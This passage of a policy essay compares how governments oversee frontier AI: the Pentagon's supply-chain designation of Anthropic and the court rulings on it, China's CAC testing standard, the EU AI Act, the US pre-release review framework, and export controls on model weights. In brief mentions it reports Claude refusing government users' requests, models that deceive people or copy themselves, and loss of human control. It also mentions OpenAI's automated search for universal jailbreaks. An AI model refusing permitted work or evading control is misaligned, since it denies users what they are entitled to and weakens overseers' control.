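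Investment limits still affect oversight. A company that cannot leave also cannot look for a more lenient regulator, which helps a home state that is serious about safety. But foreign investors usually demand to see a company's books and sometimes its technology, and a foreign acquisition brings in the buyer's regulators. Keeping them out leaves fewer outsiders who could notice a problem. This loss is probably small, since investors look mainly for commercial risks, and Meta's ownership would not have guaranteed careful testing.

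### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its power as a customer much more aggressively. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the history, most of which neither side disputes. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. That July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

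In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in domestic surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

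The department's case was about authority. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept, or the department would label it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

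Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on non-military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memorandum had justified the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

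#### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a wider range of conduct and people.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled on the older law on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once the department had a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what users typed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was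 a lack of trust, based largely on Anthropic's public criticism, and Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

The appeals court in Washington took a different view of the 2018 law. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. On 25 September, a 2–1 majority upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the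 majority read the law to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

The majority answered the point about shutting Claude down by saying that Anthropic cannot alter a model the department already has, but shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is the strongest part of the ruling, because a military that keeps an old model will fall behind and so depends on what its supplier does next. But the department depends in the same way on every company that sells it a closed model, including whichever one replaces Anthropic. The argument better explains why the Pentagon might want stricter contracts in general than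 why Anthropic was a special risk.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

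Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to require deceptive and subversive acts, and an open contractual restriction is neither. She was also concerned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute is right that a company should not decide which wars the United States fights, but "veto" overstates what Anthropic had. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

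The two rulings are partly compatible, because the laws have different definitions and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. They are harder to reconcile on why the department acted. For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's systems, while Lin's ruling removes the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argues in its petition that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse writes that the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 and will probably rehear this one. The petition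 was still pending on 20 November.

### Does an owner or buyer see more?

The best argument for state ownership as a form of safety oversight is that it gives the state more information. An owner can read the training records, question the staff and see the tests that went badly, while a regulator usually learns only what the company tells it. The advantage is greatest for models that a company uses only internally, since a state that owned the developer could at least find out about them.

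A buyer gets some of this access too. Before the Pentagon approved any new Claude model for operational use, the department and outside cloud providers ran their own security tests and evaluations without Anthropic's supervision. Few regulators have had as much access, and the department got it as a customer. But its tests covered only how the model behaved, and the department still regarded the model as opaque. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

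Owning the weights would have allowed deeper study, but the dispute suggests that access was not the main problem. Michael's memorandum warned of hidden biases and of a model degrading over time, both of which testing might detect. According to Lin, the government's record did not discuss the department's ability to test each model or explain why such tests would be insufficient. The department made its most important decision about Claude without using a source of safety evidence it already had.

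Its interests as a customer may explain this. A military wants a model that works and follows orders, and it will test for those things. It has less reason to look for harms to other people, such as Americans under surveillance. In this case the customer used its power to try to remove two restrictions that the developer regarded as safety measures. Even if elected officials should set those limits, "all lawful uses" rules out only what the law already prohibits. The government's need for the product also gave it a reason to keep working with Anthropic. While the Pentagon was calling the company an unacceptable risk, other agencies were discussing how to use its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

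A state that owns a laboratory has a worse conflict of interest than one that only buys from it, because it has money and prestige at stake and no independent supplier to argue with. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue, and force the government to give its reasons in court. Managers at a state-owned laboratory who objected to a military use would probably have been overruled in private or dismissed. In his Straits Times column *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), Ross Douthat describes one possible future as "nationalisation in all but name" and another as a corporate takeover of government. In either case, the public would no longer have two parties with different interests and access to the same facts.

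Private companies face the same conflict of interest. A company that tests its own model before a lucrative release is supervising its own investment, and it may have more to lose from bad results than a ministry would. However, a state can regulate a private company from outside. If the state owns the company, it needs a regulator that is independent of the part of government acting as owner.

The United States once had to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission did both, and critics accused it of neglecting safety for the sake of growth. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This change did not make reactors safe by itself, but regulators no longer had to promote the industry they inspected.

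South Korea's science ministry is in a position similar to the old commission's. It funds the national models, sets the tests, hears the objections and administers the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. At the briefing on the second-round results, the vice minister said the results strengthened South Korea's place as one of the world's three leading AI powers. The ministry could let a body outside its control run the last round's safety tests and publish the findings before the two finalists are chosen in February.

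## Government review before a model is released

A government can examine a model that it neither owns nor buys, either by making the examination a condition of release or by persuading the developer to agree to it. In both cases, the officials running the tests have no investment of their own to protect, which removes the worst problem with state ownership. Governments differ in what they test for. Chinese officials look mainly at the content a model produces for the public, the European Union's rules concern severe accidents and misuse, and the United States has built its review around hacking.

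| | China | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must submit | Companies offering generative AI services to the mainland public | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Nobody; developers of the strongest closed models may |
| What the tests cover | Answers, refusals and training data, mostly for illegal or politically unacceptable content | Severe risks, such as help with weapons and loss of control | Hacking ability, on a classified benchmark |
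| Who decides | The internet regulator | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can step in | An intelligence chief decides which models count; the developer decides on release |
| What the public can see | The standard and a list of accepted services | The law, a summary of the training data and some risk summaries | The executive order, but not the threshold or the detailed framework |
| What the state can forbid | Any public service that has not been through the process | Continued sale of a model, up to a recall | Nothing under the order itself |

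### China: test questions and a filing

China regulates services more than models. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the mainland public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilize people. This covers almost any general chatbot. The rules do not apply to a company that uses a model only internally or offers it only abroad. An app that only calls another company's filed model needs only a simpler registration.

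The company does the first round of testing itself or hires someone to do it. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, where officials test the model with their own questions before passing the file to the national office. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that one company failed its first attempt without learning clearly why, asked its competitors for advice, and took months to pass. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, and it publishes their names without their test results.

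The tests are less mysterious than the decisions, because China publishes the standard behind them. The current one, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets these minimums:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
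| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it avoids 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. The first group covers terrorism, violence and pornography as well as subversion and separatism, so not all of the review is censorship. Politics also shapes the questions a model should answer. These include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by training its model to avoid those subjects.

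The 90% mark is an average, so a model can pass despite doing badly on one dangerous risk. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the other 14. If a bank of 2,000 has 20 questions on some risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point. That may be tolerable for misleading advertisements, but it would be a poor way to test for help with nerve agents, where even one useful answer is unacceptable.

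None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. An earlier version of the requirements, from February 2024, told companies to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test questions or pass marks for these. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses such dangers at more length but is not binding. The numerical tests were therefore not designed to catch the problem American and British testers found in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from helping with hacking.

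China can keep a service from the public until officials are satisfied, which other governments mostly cannot do. The CAC could add a category of dangerous capabilities to its question bank much faster than a legislature could create a regulator. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, sees the same power as a warning, arguing that registration turned into licensing and gave the state a veto over what AI products may tell citizens. Both points seem right, since the review process would work for safety but nothing in its design limits it to that purpose.

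The filing requirement also has a gap when a developer releases a model's weights, which is when stopping a model matters most. The requirement applies to services for the mainland public, and publishing weights on a foreign website is not clearly such a service. A Chinese developer that runs a popular chatbot will have dealt with the CAC anyway, but about the chatbot's answers. People who download the weights can remove the refusals that the CAC tested.

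### The European Union: duties without a permit

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developer and gives the European Commission's AI Office powers to enforce them, but no European official approves a model before release.

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing it.

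By the formula for training compute, a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after roughly 16 trillion tokens, 1.5 times as many as the Japanese LLM-jp models used. South Korea's A.X K2 probably stays below the threshold despite having 688 billion parameters. If its 512 chips ran for the planned 70 days at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they performed about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and even twice that speed would keep the total under 10²⁵. Many state-backed models are smaller still, so the presumption of systemic risk would not apply to most of them. It usually doesn't apply to a ministry that fine-tunes a foreign model either, because under the Commission's guidelines the ministry becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes took more than a third of the original training compute.

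A developer above the line must evaluate its model, including by attacking it as a malicious user might. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Open-weight models get no exemption from these duties. The law leaves the details to a code of practice published in July 2025, which names four risks that every signatory must examine:

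- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of human control over the model

A signatory to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes its tests and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable in a "model report", which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The code also calls for outside evaluators in most cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is optional, but Meta still has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

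The public sees much less than the AI Office does. The developer must publish a summary of its training data, but under the code it is expected to publish a summary of the model report only where that would help reduce the risk.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. After that, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is not yet clear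 whether it would order a recall against an American company during a trade dispute.

If a model report arrives on the day of release, the AI Office has no time to read it before the model is out. This matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because a recall order would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The EU would have done better to require developers who plan to publish their weights to submit the report some weeks earlier.

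### The United States: the June order and the August framework

The American review comes before release, but the government has no stated power to require it. The review is based on the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. President Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. *New AI Executive Order*, a briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), notes that the review period was cut from 90 days to 30 before the order was issued.

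The procedure starts with a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications intelligence, consults other officials and decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its unfinished model is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

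The 30 days cover only the period before the model is released to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners then have exclusive access. A company could therefore wait more than a month to launch a model publicly. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers and their customers to plan for delays.

Classifying the benchmark is partly justified, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a detailed test of hacking ability might help hackers. But the threshold is classified too. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet it, and the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually can with federal standards. The firm also expects problems abroad, because a foreign developer would be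 giving its model to an American spy agency. That makes the design a particularly poor fit for a government that wants sovereign AI because it fears espionage.

#### An unpublished framework

The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished in early August and showed to companies at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. The administration decided not to publish the framework. It is not classified, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether it prevents companies from sharing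 models with foreign governments.

Most public information about the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the meetings. They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review and have asked companies to submit models as close to the finished product as possible.

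Meeting that last request makes the tests more accurate, because late training and safeguards can change a model's behaviour a great deal. But it also leaves less time to fix any problems found. However good the testers are, a review built around release will miss harm from internal use, because a company's own staff may already have been using the model for months.

#### Open models are left out

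The framework excludes open models, and Axios' sources say it is not meant to restrict them after release. This is backwards on safety grounds, because open models, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn once released.

The exclusion is easier to defend on the basis of what Washington can achieve. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Chinese companies have no reason to volunteer for review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed models in December, so reviewers would probably have already seen its abilities in a closed model. Reviewing only American open models could also push users towards Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, has the opposite worry, that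 the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

These arguments hold only while American open models lag behind the frontier. If a US company wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model, the framework would let it do so without prior government review. Excluding only open models that are clearly weaker than closed models already reviewed would have avoided this problem.

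### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

The government tried pre-release review on a major model before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said that GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

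OpenAI complied the next day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI was only telling officials who had access. But according to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", starting with about 20 partners. The memo is probably the better guide to the government's role, since Altman was explaining to his own staff why they could not launch.

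OpenAI had already spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It had also set the model to attack the browsers Chromium and Firefox. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of its own "critical" threshold for hacking, though it conceded that benchmarks cannot cover every way a model might be used.

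CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, then ran its own tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). On 7 July OpenAI announced that all three versions would go on public sale two days later. Holmberg (2026) confirms the date in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

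The review delayed the public launch by 13 days. So short a delay would be justified if it led to better safeguards, but there is no public evidence of whether it did. CAISI or OpenAI could have settled the matter without revealing a dangerous weakness by saying how many safeguards, if any, changed during the preview.

The review of GPT-5.6 also followed the written procedure only loosely. The order has the NSA director decide which models are covered and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. In this case, White House offices made the request and CAISI ran the tests. Altman also discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

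### Is the American review voluntary?

When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models.

The text of the order supports this. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Levi and colleagues find no penalty for staying out, and Cooper and colleagues write that companies can choose when and how to take part. According to an article in the online law journal Just Security, the president could not have imposed a licence by this order anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow one, and courts would probably stop any attempt. OpenAI was also not taken by surprise. Axios' source said that the company had been working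 with the administration on the release since before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June against two Anthropic models.

Critics on the left and right reject the label. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. It gives most weight to that June order, which it regards as an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary" regime and cites the same order along with GPT-5.6.

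Levi and colleagues also point to public pressure. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that on 24 June, two days before the GPT-5.6 preview, the White House was openly urging Meta to join the companies already submitting models. Levi and colleagues think a company that declines may also lose government contracts or early access to other firms' models. One of Axios' sources said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That gives companies an incentive to take part, but the dispute with the Pentagon had already shown them what losing the government's favour could involve.

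The critics' account of OpenAI's motive goes further than the evidence. The Center for American Progress is "certain" that OpenAI took note of what happened to Anthropic. It very likely did, but that does not show that fear was the deciding factor. OpenAI also wanted to help write the framework, and said that cooperating was the best route to a broad launch within weeks. GPT-5.6 is also limited evidence about the August framework, which came later. The Center acknowledges that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos.

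However, the legal protection is weaker than the White House's answer implies. Section 3(c) establishes only that Section 3 does not authorize a licence, though it is often described as a ban on licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export control. It also gives no one an enforceable right under the order, so a developer could not sue to enforce the order's 30-day limit if officials kept its model for 60 days.

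A court might still help, as Just Security expects, but its ruling would probably come too late. Anthropic waited almost six months for a judgment against the Pentagon's designation under the older of the two laws, while OpenAI's delay lasted 13 days. A company whose model may be overtaken within a few months will rarely find it worth suing over a delay of a few weeks, even if it is sure to win.

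Review is therefore voluntary under the law, but the word "voluntary" is misleading for a company with a closed frontier model, which can refuse but cannot find out beforehand what the consequences will be. The word is also misleading for most other developers, because nobody has asked them to take part. Axios' sources expect many companies with weaker models to be left out, and those companies will get early access to the strongest models only if officials choose them as trusted partners.

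A licence comes with a published standard and a decision that its holder can rely on. OpenAI got neither, so "licensing" isn't quite the right word either. The White House insisted afterwards that it had made no decision. If so, OpenAI had nothing to appeal, and no official has vouched for the model. OpenAI bore some of the burdens of a licence without its protections, which may be why the company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

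Like the American framework, China's "recommended" testing standard and Europe's code of practice are formally optional. But a company that ignores the standard or declines to sign the code still knows which law it must satisfy. The American framework has no law behind it, so its force depends on what the administration in office might do.

### State disclosure laws and the bills in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and release a report with each new model summarizing their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days,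 or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern but sets a shorter limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging among state and foreign lawmakers around published safety frameworks of this kind.

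Neither state can stop a release. A developer that announces a weak plan and follows it has largely complied. But unlike the federal review, the laws cover open-weight models, apply to every large developer and make documents public. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries cover a danger that reviews before release leave out, although the state has to rely on the company's own assessment.

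Several members of Congress want to go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory reviews by the Energy Department in September 2025, and Hawley repeated the call when Trump signed the June order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order made a law requiring reviews easier to write, because any mandatory system would need a government benchmark that shows when a model is dangerous. That is true for hacking, but Congress would need to add tests for other dangers and decide how much of the benchmark could remain secret.

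As of early December 2026 there were three main proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It grew out of a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the part on frontier models into a bill within seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. As introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combined disclosure with third-party audits and emergency orders to suspend a model, both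 of which Whitford (2026) describes in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*. Trahan has since revised the bill. The current version sets no binding safety standards, so a regulator could stop a model in an emergency but could not tell developers beforehand what level of safety would be enough.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a true licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It would give a US regulator, with authority defined by Congress, the power that China already has over services offered to the public. The James Madison Institute's objection to White House vetting also applies here, because a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. A statute can reduce that risk by limiting the grounds for refusal and letting a court review refusals quickly,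 whereas the present arrangement carries the same risk without either limit.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models that staff are already using. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This is the best of the three proposals for overseeing internal use, because evaluators would not have to wait for a launch date. The evaluators would need safeguards against becoming too close to the companies they work in, as bank examiners do.

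None of the three is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after enactment. Even if the next Congress passed the act in its first month, those measures would not start until the middle of 2028, and the unpublished framework could govern American releases until then.

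## When a model counts as exported

Export control is compulsory, unlike the federal review of new models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives officials the power to control exports, and a company that exports a controlled item without the required licence breaks the law. Officials could use this power on an AI model without a new law if the model is the kind of thing the act controls and if letting foreigners use it counts as exporting it, but both points are in dispute.

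### Goods, software and know-how

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, regulates physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. This includes blueprints and even an engineer's advice over the phone. BIS gives each type of controlled item a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

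A licence is government permission for particular exports, and it can carry conditions. For example, under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company that wants to sell certain advanced chips to China must ship no more than half of what it sells to American customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips. US controls still apply once an item is abroad, and sending it to another country or changing its user or purpose may require a licence.

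US law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. For example, if a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an employee who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, this counts as an export to China. The rule covers technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not letting someone run a finished program. The export regulations mostly don't cover information and software that anyone can obtain.

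### The first control on weights

The first US export control on model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) put into effect on 13 January 2025. The rule gave weights their own classification, 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so weights counted as know-how rather than software. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control did not cover open-weight models or closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

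That threshold was so high that Grok-3, released a month later, was the first model estimated to cross it. The threshold was also only a rough measure of danger, because a large mixture-of-experts model with relatively few active parameters could stay below it and be exported from the United States without the new licence.

The rule also extended US jurisdiction to closed weights above the threshold that a foreign data centre had produced with controlled American chips, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Fine-tuning or compressing the model did not end the control. A French company that trained a very large closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips might therefore have needed American permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. Few national models would have been large enough to be covered, but the rule shows that a state can need foreign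 consent to share a model it owns, even if the model was trained at home.

An exception let companies from a list of allied countries receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met certain security guidelines. The rule also warned American cloud companies about training a covered model for customers from outside those countries. According to AGORA's copy, they should ask whether the customer plans to export the weights and, if so, seek a licence or remind the customer to get one. A cloud company that did not do this risked aiding a violation.

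Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS told his officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused confusion. When BIS wrote the rule, it had moved an older licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations anywhere in the world. Exporters asked whether that requirement still applied, and Holland & Knight (2026) reports that BIS had to confirm that it did. Pillsbury, another law firm, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule.

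The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, writing in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS also removed 4E091, the control on model weights. The United States therefore no longer has an export control specific to model weights. General bans on helping weapons programmes and certain foreign military intelligence services still apply. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026 when it treated access to two models as an export.

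### Is hosted access an export?

Even in force, 4E091 would not have stopped a foreigner from using a closed model on an American server, which is how most people abroad use the strongest models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that what crosses the border in such cases is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The argument that this is an export anyway has three steps:

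1. The purpose of export control is to keep dangerous capabilities from certain foreigners.
2. Someone who can use a model over the internet obtains its capabilities.
3. Therefore hosted access gives a foreigner the very thing that export control exists to withhold, and should count as an export.

The first step is persuasive as an account of what governments want. A foreign hacker trying to break into a power company's network doesn't need a model's weights if a hosted model will write the attack. The step is weaker as a reading of the law, because the 2018 act controls items, and a capability is not an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that information counts as technology only if someone needs it to develop, produce or use another item that Commerce controls. The government has not identified any such item for the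 models it restricted.

The second step is only partly true. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observes that a foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server uses it as if it were on their own hard drive. This is a fair objection to any rule that depends on where the file is stored, but someone who uses a hosted AI model gets none of the lasting control that comes with holding the weights.

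The conclusion therefore depends on treating two kinds of capability as the same. A foreign army that holds a model's weights can keep using the model, while a hosted customer relies on a service that the provider can monitor and withdraw. This difference matters little for some harms, since a customer who gets one working attack can keep it, but it matters a great deal for others, such as building a military system around the model. By the same argument, every useful program that foreigners run on American servers would also count as an export.

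A narrower version avoids most of these problems. If a model gives a user in another country instructions for building a controlled item, the answer itself may be an export of technology, just as an engineer's advice would be. That would justify monitoring a model's answers to foreign users on controlled subjects, but answers on ordinary subjects, such as recipes, would not count as exports.

### What BIS told cloud companies

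The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed similar questions in three advisory opinions, well before today's chatbots existed. In the first, BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing capacity over the internet is a service, not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. It would be exporting if it also sent customers controlled software or unpublished technical instructions.

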